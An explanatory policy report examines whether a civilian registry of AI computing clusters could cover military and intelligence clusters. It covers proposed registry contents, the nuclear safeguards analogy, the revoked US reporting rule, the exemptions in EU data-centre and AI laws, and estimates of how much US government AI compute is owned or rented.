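# Could a Civilian Compute Registry Cover Military and Intelligence AI Clusters?

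## What is a compute registry, and why are military clusters the hard case?

A compute registry is an official list of large AI computing clusters that records each cluster's owner and location and the type and number of its chips. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work on one task. The most demanding such task is training, in which an AI model learns from data. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. That many chips need a building with its own cooling plant and as much electricity as a town, so people who want governments to oversee advanced AI often start with a list of these buildings.

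Chips differ in speed, so writers on the subject measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of proposals for enforcing AI treaties, puts a 10-megawatt facility at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly one kilowatt each. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so this rule of thumb understates the capacity of a modern site.

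There is no agreement on how large a cluster must be to require registration. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cover any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. In 2023 the US government set its threshold at 10^20 operations per second. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the US threshold was about 100,000 H100s, roughly 6,000 times the treaty's. Very few clusters would have met the US threshold, while the treaty's would bring in university laboratories and mid-sized companies.

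### What an entry would hold

A useful entry would list the owner, operator, site, chip type and number, electrical power and networking. Owner and operator need separate lines because the company that buys the chips may rent the building and run someone else's work there. Chip type and number together give the computing capacity. Power is a check on both, since a declaration of 50,000 H100s does not fit with a meter reading of 90 megawatts. Networking determines whether the hall holds one cluster or several, because chips connected by slow links cannot easily train a single model.

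A compute registry shows only where a large training run could happen, not what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more intrusive record, a registry of chip use, in which operators log whether each workload trains a model or runs a finished one, which model it involves, and how big the workload is.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) treats reports of large data centers as a way for a government to assure itself that no company is conducting a secret run on its territory. A list of these data centers would also help countries check compliance with an AI treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into confirming that declared uses of computing power are what the parties say they are and confirming that there are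 no undeclared uses. To rule out undeclared uses, inspectors must account for everything that runs in the known data centers and look for hidden ones, and both tasks require a list of the known ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. They expect most existing capacity to enter the registry through declarations by its owners. Without declarations, outsiders currently know much more about who owns the chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company that owns them, but identified the facilities for only about 15% of the chips. Epoch looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so a determined government could find more.

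### The nuclear model

The idea of a compute registry borrows from nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relies on each country's own system for tracking that material, called a state system of accounting and control. Plant operators measure and record the material that arrives, leaves and is on hand. A national authority collects these records and reports to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors then visit the plant, compare its records with the reports, and count, weigh and sample enough of the material to test whether the figures balance.

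A compute registry would be the national half of a similar arrangement for chips. Belfield imagines an International AI Agency that would harmonize and monitor domestic regimes. The draft treaty would give each country 120 days to locate and inventory its clusters and move them into declared facilities, which inspectors could visit. Belfield supports the analogy by noting that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods under export control have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

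The analogy with nuclear material is weaker on use, because undeclared plutonium is itself the concern, while 50,000 undeclared chips could serve many purposes, most of them harmless. Nuclear accounting also leaves out military material, the counterpart of military clusters. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States, let the IAEA inspect only the civilian facilities they choose to offer, so the agency does not account for their weapons material.

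### To list, to inspect, to set rules, to punish

The word "jurisdiction" covers four separate powers, so whether a civilian agency (a government body outside the armed forces, the defense ministry and the intelligence services) could have jurisdiction over a military cluster is four questions. To keep them apart, suppose that a cloud company owns 120,000 H100-equivalents in a hall on a commercial campus and runs them under contract for an intelligence agency. By the rule of thumb above, the hall draws about 120 megawatts.

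The power to list lets a registry office require a company to submit an entry, but not check whether the entry is accurate. A cloud company, for example, would fill in a form with its name and the data center's address, chips and power in megawatts. If the data center held 160,000 chips and the company reported a different number, the office could not tell from the form. The registry's rules would determine whether the company must also name an intelligence agency as its customer, and whether the list is public or open only to a few officials.

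To do that, the office needs the power to inspect. Its staff could then enter the hall, count the racks, compare a sample of serial numbers with the form and read the electricity meter. They would not have to see any of the intelligence agency's code, but they would be in a room where secret work goes on.

The power to set rules would give the office a say in what happens at the cluster. An office that could only list and inspect might know a good deal about the cluster but have no control over its use. One rule might order the company to give notice before any training run of more than 10^26 operations, the size at which the US government began to ask for reports on models in 2023. The imagined cluster could complete such a run in under ten days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about a month at the efficiency that real runs achieve.

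Finally, the office may be able to punish the company by fining it or stopping the run, or the government could cut off the company's supply of new chips, as Belfield proposes for developers who refuse oversight. These powers are awkward to use in the imagined case. The company might add a fine to its next bill to the intelligence agency, so that one part of the government would be paying another. If the office ordered the run to stop, a civilian official would be halting an intelligence program.

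Belfield's plan for regulating private developers introduces all of these powers over a period of years, from notices about large data centers to usage reports, inspections, halted runs and sanctions. A government could stop at any stage, and it could stop earlier for military clusters than for commercial ones.

### The American attempt

The United States came close to having a registry. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which told the Commerce Department to require any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied to machines in a single data center with links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.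 Commerce had to consult the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence about the lasting threshold, so military and intelligence officials had a say in which clusters would count.

The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to AI developers in January 2024. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, then published a proposed rule in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024. Companies would have had to email the bureau every quarter about any cluster above the threshold, including those they planned to acquire within six months, and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Their answers would have been confidential. The bureau raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the reference to a single data center, so linked buildings could have been counted as one cluster. It estimated that zero to 15 companies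 exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

The proposed rule was based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand reports from "any person" and inspect premises and property. The rule used only the power to demand reports.

The rule was not entirely clear about military clusters. It applied to any "covered U.S. person", a term that included citizens, permanent residents, people located in the United States and entities organized under American law. The definition did not name federal agencies, and it had no exception for defense contractors. On its face, the rule would have required the cloud company in the imagined case to report. It is much more doubtful that the Defense Department (which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War) would have had to report its own chips. Nothing suggests that the bureau intended this. It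 justified the rule on defense grounds, saying that the government had to know what companies were building so that arms makers could get capable and reliable models. The bureau seems to have considered the armed forces only as beneficiaries of the reporting.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had made the rule final.

As of December 2026, no government appears to keep a general registry of AI compute, though the evidence is strongest for the United States. The European Union has a database of data centers, but built it to track energy use. The closest American project is also about energy. On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical office, proposed a yearly survey of every data center with a design capacity of at least one megawatt. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes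 Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the expected number of respondents at 1,400. One megawatt is about 1,000 H100-equivalents, so the survey would cover data centers far below the old Commerce threshold. The notice does not specify whether responding would be mandatory, although the EIA had earlier told Congress that it planned a mandatory survey.

Even so, the survey would not amount to a registry. It would collect data on electricity, and the EIA would publish only totals, under a confidentiality law that limits the answers to statistical use, so a regulator could not look up a site in it. The energy law that Trump signed on December 3, 2026 is even less like a registry. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) explains that the law has utilities report separately the electricity they sell to data centers.

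Commerce has gone back to monitoring foreign users. A November 2026 rule, which EconoTimes describes in *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), requires an export license for chips going to data centers abroad that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. An American company that builds a cluster a hundred times that size at home, for its own use, has no general duty to report it to Commerce.

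### Why military clusters are the hard case

The US legal term "national security system" helps identify the clusters at issue. It covers federal information systems used for intelligence, for cryptology connected with national security, for the command of military forces, as part of a weapon, or for other work critical to a military or intelligence mission. It also covers systems that handle classified information. Payroll and other routine office systems do not count merely because a military agency uses them. The definition includes systems that a contractor runs for an agency, so it could cover the privately owned hall in the imagined case.

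Classified information is marked by an authorized official as needing protection because its release could damage national security. Its level, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depends on how severe the damage would be. A person needs both a clearance and a work-related reason to see it. A cluster's data and models may be classified even when its building is in public view. The customer's name or the cluster's existence may also be classified.

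A proposed U.S. disclosure law for data centers already treats federal facilities separately. The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, a Senate bill, would require operators of data centers of 25 megawatts or more to report their electricity and water use, with penalties of up to $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to report. It exempts centers owned and operated exclusively by or for the federal government from this requirement, and it mentions the intelligence agencies by name. The White House budget office would write separate standards for those centers, with exemptions to protect national security. The bill makes these exceptions even though it doesn't require operators to report anything about their chips.

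A chip registry would require more, and from agencies that are unusually able to refuse. They can classify the facts that an entry would contain, and they control who enters their buildings. Baker and colleagues also count national intelligence work among their six ways of verifying an AI treaty, so a civilian registrar might depend on intelligence agencies to find other people's undeclared clusters while having no way to find the agencies' own. Those clusters could be among the most consequential, since models trained for cyberattack or the command of weapons are the kind a registry is meant to help track.

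## Which AI clusters do defense and intelligence agencies use, and who owns them?

American defense and intelligence agencies get their AI computing in four ways. They own some machines. They rent capacity in cloud data centers that companies built for secret work. They lease land to developers, who build private data centers on it and sometimes pay the rent in computing. They also buy services that run in the same commercial clusters that other customers use. A registry office would normally ask the owner of the chips to file the entry, and in three of these four arrangements the owner is a company.

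### Machines that the government owns

The best-documented military machines belong to the nuclear weapons laboratories. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the warheads. *El Capitan*, a technical profile, lists 44,544 AMD chips and a peak power draw of 34.8 megawatts. Each chip is about as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so the machine equals roughly 44,000 H100s.

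These figures are public, although El Capitan does secret work. The machine debuted at the top of the public ranking of supercomputers, according to TOP500's *No. 1 since November 2024*. Tom's Hardware's *AMD-powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer* adds that the agency planned one more full-scale benchmark before moving the machine to a classified network. Even here, a private contractor, Lawrence Livermore National Security, runs the laboratory for the government.

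Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) will build two more weapons-laboratory machines, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos National Laboratory using Nvidia processors (NNSA, 2026). NNSA expects them to be in full use in 2027 and 2028. The announcement gives no chip counts.

The Defense Department's own supercomputing centers are small by comparison. They belong to the High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP), which Congress established in 1992, according to GovCIO's *NPS Launches First New NVIDIA AI Supercomputer in US Military*. HPCMP's *New HPC systems at the US Army Engineer Research and Development Center* put the program's total at about 120 petaflops after a purchase from the 2022 budget. (A petaflop is 10^15 calculations per second.) El Capitan alone reached 1,742 petaflops when it was first ranked. HPCMP's total is out of date, but not all of its newer purchases are large.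 One system that it expected to bring into service for the Air Force in 2026 has 16 H100s and six lesser Nvidia chips, which is close to the very low threshold in the draft treaty on superintelligence. The same notice mentions "other restricted-access systems" without naming them.

### Commercial clouds for secret work

A cloud region is a group of data centers that a cloud company runs as one unit. For classified work, the company builds a region with no connection to the public internet and staffs it with people who hold clearances. Amazon opened the first one for the CIA in 2014. Since December 2022 the Pentagon has bought cloud services at every classification level from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract with a $9 billion ceiling.

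The companies do not publish how many AI chips these regions hold. The best available figure comes from a plan Amazon announced in November 2025 to spend up to $50 billion adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, with construction starting in 2026. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or about 30 times as many as El Capitan has. Civilian agencies will use part of this capacity, because the plan covers Amazon's region for sensitive unclassified data as well as its Secret and Top Secret regions.

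The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, has hired HPE to provide a private cloud for highly classified workloads that cannot move to the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Digitimes reports that these workloads include AI model training, intelligence processing and mission planning. HPE normally sells this product, GreenLake, as a service, with equipment on the customer's premises and charges based on use.

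The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hired HPE in 2021 to build a high-performance computing system. According to HPE's announcement, the contract was worth $2 billion over ten years and the machines would be housed in a data center owned by another company, QTS. A registry entry for that system would need to name HPE for the equipment, QTS for the building and the NSA for the work.

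Frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, also reach classified networks through these clouds. An analyst on such a network cannot log in to an AI company's website, so the company or its cloud partner installs a copy of the finished model on chips inside the classified region, where it runs. The AI company has usually trained the model in an ordinary commercial cluster.

An agency's model supplier can change quickly. Anthropic's models were deeply embedded in military systems when the company and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using them for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated that about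 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September 10, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that Palantir built, had switched months earlier.

When an agency switches AI models, its work may also move from one cloud company's chips to another's. A registry entry that named a cluster's military users could therefore go out of date within months, while an entry listing the building, the chips and their owner would stay accurate for years.

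### Private data centers on federal land

In the past two years the armed forces and the Energy Department have started offering land to data center developers. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) announced in March that the Army had chosen the investment firm Carlyle for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The developers would finance, build, run and dismantle the centers. The deals were not final, and the Army still had to negotiate the leases.

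DefenseScoop reported that the Army sought to "maximize" its financial return on the land in an earlier request for proposals. In Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*, an Army spokesperson said the Army would now receive "a key portion" of the computing capacity instead of cash, under 50-year leases that would let the developers sell the excess commercially. The article also cites a local estimate of three gigawatts for the Fort Bliss complex. Nobody has published the size of the Army's portion, but if it were only 5%, the Army would have 150 megawatts there, more than four times the peak draw of El Capitan.

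The Army widened the program on November 19, 2026, the date that J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) gives for a new request for proposals. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, names the nine bases:

- Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington
- Fort Bragg, North Carolina
- Fort Hood, Texas
- Fort McCoy, Wisconsin
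- Fort Rucker, Alabama
- Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas
- Blue Grass Army Depot, Kentucky
- Tooele Army Depot, Utah
- Sierra Army Depot, California

These leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension, and proposals are due by January 18, 2027.

In this round the Army seems to want electricity at least as much as computing. It prefers a power plant with a data center beside it and will consider a power plant alone, but it won't consider a data center alone, according to the request quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). If the public grid fails, the developer must restore power within an hour and keep it on for at least 14 days. Cook describes this as a duty to keep the leased site running, but *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) says the developer must keep the base running. Udinmwen's reading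 fits the Army's interests better, since new Pentagon rules will require most bases to manage for at least three months without outside supplies.

A cluster powered by its own on-site plant may barely show up in a utility's records, so an inspector checking the owner's declaration to the registry would have to read the meter at the plant, inside an Army base.

In October 2025, the Air Force offered land at five bases for data center projects of at least 100 megawatts. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, private companies will own the data centers and mainly serve commercial customers. The Air Force neither requires nor guarantees any use of them by its own units. Where it can, it will move the base fence so that data center staff do not have to pass through base security, which would leave the Air Force's ownership of the land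 as the site's only military connection.

The Energy Department is leasing out parts of its old nuclear sites. The investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government used to enrich uranium, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The project, including its power plants, will cost more than $100 billion in private money and be completed in 2031. At Savannah River in South Carolina, which made about 36 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, the NNSA has chosen the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data center, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The department also asked for private proposals at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but did not accept them, Pounds reports in *DOE dialing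 back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

When the government leases out its land for a data center, it can have more access than it would to a private campus. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) notes that the government may keep ownership, regulatory authority and inspection rights on federal land. A registry office could in principle ask for lease clauses that require the tenant to declare its chips and admit civilian inspectors. But the agency leasing out the land, which at Fort Bliss is the Army, would have to agree.

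### Commercial clusters with military customers

Most Pentagon staff access AI through GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok were added in August 2026. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Staff use them for planning documents, logistics and paperwork.

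Use of the portal has grown fast. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official, James Mazol, who said in September that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used it, about 500,000 of them more or less daily. At the start of the second Trump administration, roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, and Mazol described their tools as "homebrew" models from the Air Force's research laboratory and elsewhere. He also said the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks and to its most restricted programs.

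It is hard to identify the specific chips that run GenAI.mil. Google generally serves government customers from its ordinary data centers and separates their data with software, so some of the same halls may handle both Army work and consumer requests. The models are also trained on commercial clusters. xAI, for instance, built Colossus in Memphis to train Grok, and by 2025 the cluster held about 200,000 Nvidia chips, more than four times as many as El Capitan.

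A registry that covered only commercial clusters would still include ones like Colossus, unless the law defined military computing so broadly that one military customer exempted the whole cluster.

### How much does the government own, and how much does it rent?

No official figure exists for the government's share of American AI computing, so it can only be estimated roughly. Koopmanschap and Barten's survey cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. In a 2025 Epoch AI dataset of large AI machines, about three quarters of the capacity was in the United States. That proportion may have shifted, so the estimate here uses a range of 10 to 15 million chips for the country.

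Among government machines, El Capitan has about 45,000 chips. The Energy Department's science laboratories have two older machines, Frontier and Aurora, with about 100,000 slower chips between them. ExecutiveGov reports that Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is building two more with Nvidia and Oracle: Equinox, with 10,000 chips and due in 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000. Together, the machines have about 155,000 chips without Solstice and 255,000 with it, or 1% to 2.5% of the national total. El Capitan, the only one of the five built for weapons work, has less than half a percent of the national total.

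Secret machines could raise the government's share. To reach 5%, the government would have to own at least 250,000 more chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, these would cost nearly $8 billion, not including buildings or power. The intelligence budget is large enough for that, but so many deliveries would be hard to hide from the suppliers. Total government ownership, civilian and military, is probably 1% to 5%.

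The rented share is much less certain. GenAI.mil may not need many chips. If one chip can serve 50 heavy users, half a million heavy users would need 10,000 chips, or about 0.1% of the national total. The main uncertainty is the classified regions, because neither their number of AI chips nor the intelligence agencies' use of them is public. The available information is consistent with a rented share of anywhere from 0.1% to a few percent. Amazon's planned expansion alone could equal roughly 10% of today's national total, although that total will have grown by the time Amazon finishes.

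The trend is mostly toward renting. The Pentagon went from homemade models to commercial ones in under two years, and the Army is accepting computing capacity as rent from data centers far larger than any it has built. But one large budget request might move the Pentagon toward ownership. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department asked for $29.5 billion for fiscal year 2027 to modernize its AI supercomputing and expand secure computing under the name "AI Arsenal". If all of that went to chips at $31,000 each, it would buy about 950,000 of them, or 6% to 10% of the national total. The real number would be lower because some of the money would go to buildings, power and networking, and some might go to rented capacity. Still, a purchase near that scale would make the Pentagon a major owner.

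For now, though, the contractor matters as much as the agency. Amazon knows how many chips are in its classified regions, and Carlyle will know how many are at Fort Bliss. Companies like these are used to reporting to civilian agencies, and a civilian registrar could approach them without first getting the Pentagon's agreement. Their government contracts may forbid them to answer, so disclosure could still depend on the agency.

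A bipartisan Senate bill proposed in October 2026 would have the secretary of defense create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The Pentagon would set the terms of the reporting, so a civilian registrar would gain little from it directly.

### The Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon has become less open about its side of the arrangement. In November 2026 it gave the name Super Intelligence Office to its Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads AI adoption across the department. The new name does not mean that the office has a superintelligent system; it follows a September executive order by Trump that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

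*Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the renamed office's redesigned website lists only two leaders, its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, and omits basic details of its structure and priorities that earlier versions gave. Spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven program. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, called reorganizing normal but said that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." A former military official warned that without transparency AI could be misused or misapplied.

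None of the missing information was about chips. But a registrar would need to know whom to ask about the Pentagon's clusters, and this office would be the obvious place to start.

### China and Britain

China publishes no total for its military computing, and the line between military and civilian machines is blurred there too. The armed forces' National University of Defense Technology designed the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, but it is housed in a national center in Guangzhou that also serves universities and companies. In 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to several of China's national supercomputing centers and chip designers for supporting military work. In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 97 AI chips, nearly all American-designed, in the Chinese armed forces' public purchase records. Those records are far too incomplete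 to show how much computing the armed forces have.

Britain also rents. The *Financial Times* reported in 2021 that the country's three main intelligence agencies had signed a deal with Amazon to host classified material. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave Google Cloud a £400 million contract for a separate, secure cloud. AWE, the state-owned company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads, has its own supercomputers. Britain's best-known AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, is a civilian research cluster of about 5,400 Nvidia chips. No comparable figure is public for the ministry or the intelligence agencies.

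## How do existing AI and data-center rules treat military computing?

Most laws on AI and data centers leave out at least some military computing through an exclusion, a clause that puts a class of facilities or systems outside the law from the start. The wording of these exclusions varies widely. It matters most for clusters that a company owns and an agency rents, perhaps alongside other customers, which are the most common kind of military cluster.

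### The European database of data centers

The closest thing to a civilian compute registry is a database that the European Commission opened in September 2024. Every EU data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment is supposed to report to it once a year. A data center of that size could hold about 500 H100-equivalents, so the threshold is far below the old American one.

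*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data-center operators to report each site's owner, operator, municipality, and installed power. It does not require them to report chips or networking, as a compute registry would. Most of the other fields concern energy and water, including total consumption, use of backup generators, renewable power, and waste heat.

Verizon's published return for a small data center in Saint-Denis, near Paris, is an example of an entry (Verizon 2026). The site opened in July 2017, has 764 kilowatts of equipment, and is a colocation center, meaning that customers install their own machines there. The form has no field for customers' names, and the Commission lets operators collect any figures they need from customers anonymously. If a defense ministry rents a few racks in a commercial data center, the database may therefore already include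 their electricity use in the site's total, without naming the ministry.

Individual entries in the database are confidential. The Commission can see all of them, each country can see those on its own territory, and the public can see only national and EU-wide totals. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced the confidentiality clause to lobbying by Microsoft and by DigitalEurope, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Legal experts warned that the clause might break the EU's transparency rules. A government might want a similar list of military clusters that only officials can read, but the EU restricted access to protect commercial secrets, and military sites don't have to appear in its database.

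The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023) is the energy efficiency law that established the database. Article 12 exempts data centers "used for, or providing their services exclusively with the final aim of," defense and civil protection (disaster response).

The exemption can be read in two ways. "Exclusively" clearly limits the centers that provide services, such as a cloud company's, but less clearly limits the centers "used for" defense. If it does not limit the latter, a hall that a defense ministry shares with a civilian tenant might be entirely exempt. In its guidance, the EUDCA, the trade association of European data center operators, reads the exemption more narrowly, as an exclusive-use test. A site is fully exempt, but only if defense or civil protection is its exclusive function. The narrower reading is probably right, because under the wider one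 a single army contract could remove a large commercial data center from the database.

The exemption also omits intelligence agencies. A data hall that served only a civilian intelligence agency might not qualify, although its government could argue that the EU treaties leave national security to each member country.

Outsiders cannot tell how many sites rely on the exemption. The EU rules do not require operators to claim it, and too few data centers reported in the first year for a missing site to stand out. Around 770 reported, or about 36% of those eligible, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Most of the nearly 1,400 missing sites presumably belonged to ordinary businesses that were late or did not know about the rule.

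### Does the new EU rating scheme keep the exemption?

The Commission is now adding a label to the database that will grade each data center from A to G on its energy and water use. The 2024 regulation did not mention military sites, so operators had to look up the exemption in the directive. A draft from March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), wrote the exemption into the reporting rules with a slight change. It exempted centers that support the defense and civil protection "of a Member State", wherever in the EU they are.

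Under the regulation's wording, a data hall in Ireland that served only the French defense ministry would be exempt, but one in Germany that served only American forces would not. The hall in Germany does seem to fit the directive's exemption, and a court would probably follow the directive, because the Commission cannot use a regulation of this type to override the law that authorizes it.

A revised draft in July still exempted centers that support defense and civil protection, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). The Commission presented the scheme on September 21. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The exemption in the directive stands until Parliament and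 the Council amend it, whatever the scheme's final wording.

The labels are due from August 2027, and anyone will be able to look up a site's label. This could make exempt centers easier to spot, because people will notice a large data center without a label if nearly all the others have one.

So far the Commission can do little more than list data centers. Linklaters notes that the first review of the scheme, due by the end of 2028, may consider auditing some of the reported data. The Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Article 12(2) exempts military sites only from the duty to report, so lawmakers will have to decide separately whether those standards apply to them.

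### The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and models, regardless of the building they run in. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes AI systems to the extent that people market or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a contractor does the work.

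The phrase "in so far" allows regulators to split a system by its uses. *Recital 24*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems with both civilian and military uses. If a company sells the same AI system to hospitals and to an army, the company must comply with the Act because the system has a civilian purpose, but the army's own use falls outside the Act. Under the same recital, if an army lends a purely military system to the police, even for a week, the police must make sure that it complies.

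The Act excludes national security but covers public security, which includes ordinary policing, and the two are hard to tell apart in practice. A post on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, argues that this difficulty will add to legal uncertainty. For example, a domestic intelligence service that used one system against both foreign spies and drug gangs would be using it for both an excluded purpose and a covered one.

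Under the Act, developers of high-risk AI for law enforcement, migration and border control will have to register it in a closed section of an EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Lawmakers could have put military systems in the same section, but they left them out of the Act altogether. The recital gives two reasons: the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each country, and public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

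The first reason concerns the division of powers between the EU and its member states. It would not apply to a national registry, because a country that kept its own list would give up no authority over its armed forces. The argument from international law is also weaker for a registry than for the AI Act, because the laws of war limit how armed forces may use a weapon but don't require anyone to declare a data center.

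The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The treaty excludes all matters of national defense, a limit that goes back to the organization's founding statute of 1949. Governments may choose whether to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities are supposed to respect international law and the country's democratic institutions either way.

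If a treaty on compute registries copied these two clauses, it would cover no army clusters, and it would cover intelligence clusters only where a government volunteered them. The distinction would also be awkward to apply to agencies that are both military and intelligence, such as the American NSA, an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department.

### American inventories, state laws and bills

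The US government already publishes lists of its own AI uses under Executive Order 13960, which Trump issued in December 2020. The order requires agencies to prepare a yearly inventory of uses that are neither classified nor sensitive. It does not apply to AI used in defense or national security systems "in whole or in part", so it leaves out systems that are only partly military. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, covers these mixed systems because part of their purpose is civilian.

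The White House budget office's April 2025 guidance also excuses the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses. A chatbot that answers Pentagon employees' questions about their pay can therefore be missing from the inventories, even though it has nothing to do with weapons or secrets. The office's 2024 guidance was somewhat stricter because it required agencies to release totals for uses they did not list individually. Totals would be of some value in a compute registry too, since even one figure for all military chips would show whether the armed forces held 1% of national capacity or 20%.

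These inventories list uses, and the government keeps a separate inventory of its data centers. Neither kind of inventory regulates private companies, which is the purpose of the new state laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it places most of its duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, also focus on large developers. None of these laws would require the Pentagon to report its own clusters, and a state cannot regulate a federal agency directly unless Congress agrees.

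California's law still covers a developer with defense contracts, with two limits. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer need not assess what the armed forces might lawfully do with its model. The law also does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

The contract clause would be a serious weakness in a compute registry. Suppose the registry's law required a cloud company to report a cluster's location, but the company's contract with an intelligence agency forbade it. Under a clause like California's, the contract would override the reporting requirement. The agency helps write the contract, so it could exempt any cluster it rented by adding a sentence, and the registry office might never learn of it.

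In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced AI systems. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a developer that released a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill covers any "person" who develops such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, which would include a contractor that sells its model to both the public and the Pentagon. It probably would not cover a model that the Pentagon trained on its own machines for its own use, since that model would not enter commerce. American courts also presume that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government. The bill could therefore leave out the Pentagon's own projects even without a military exemption.

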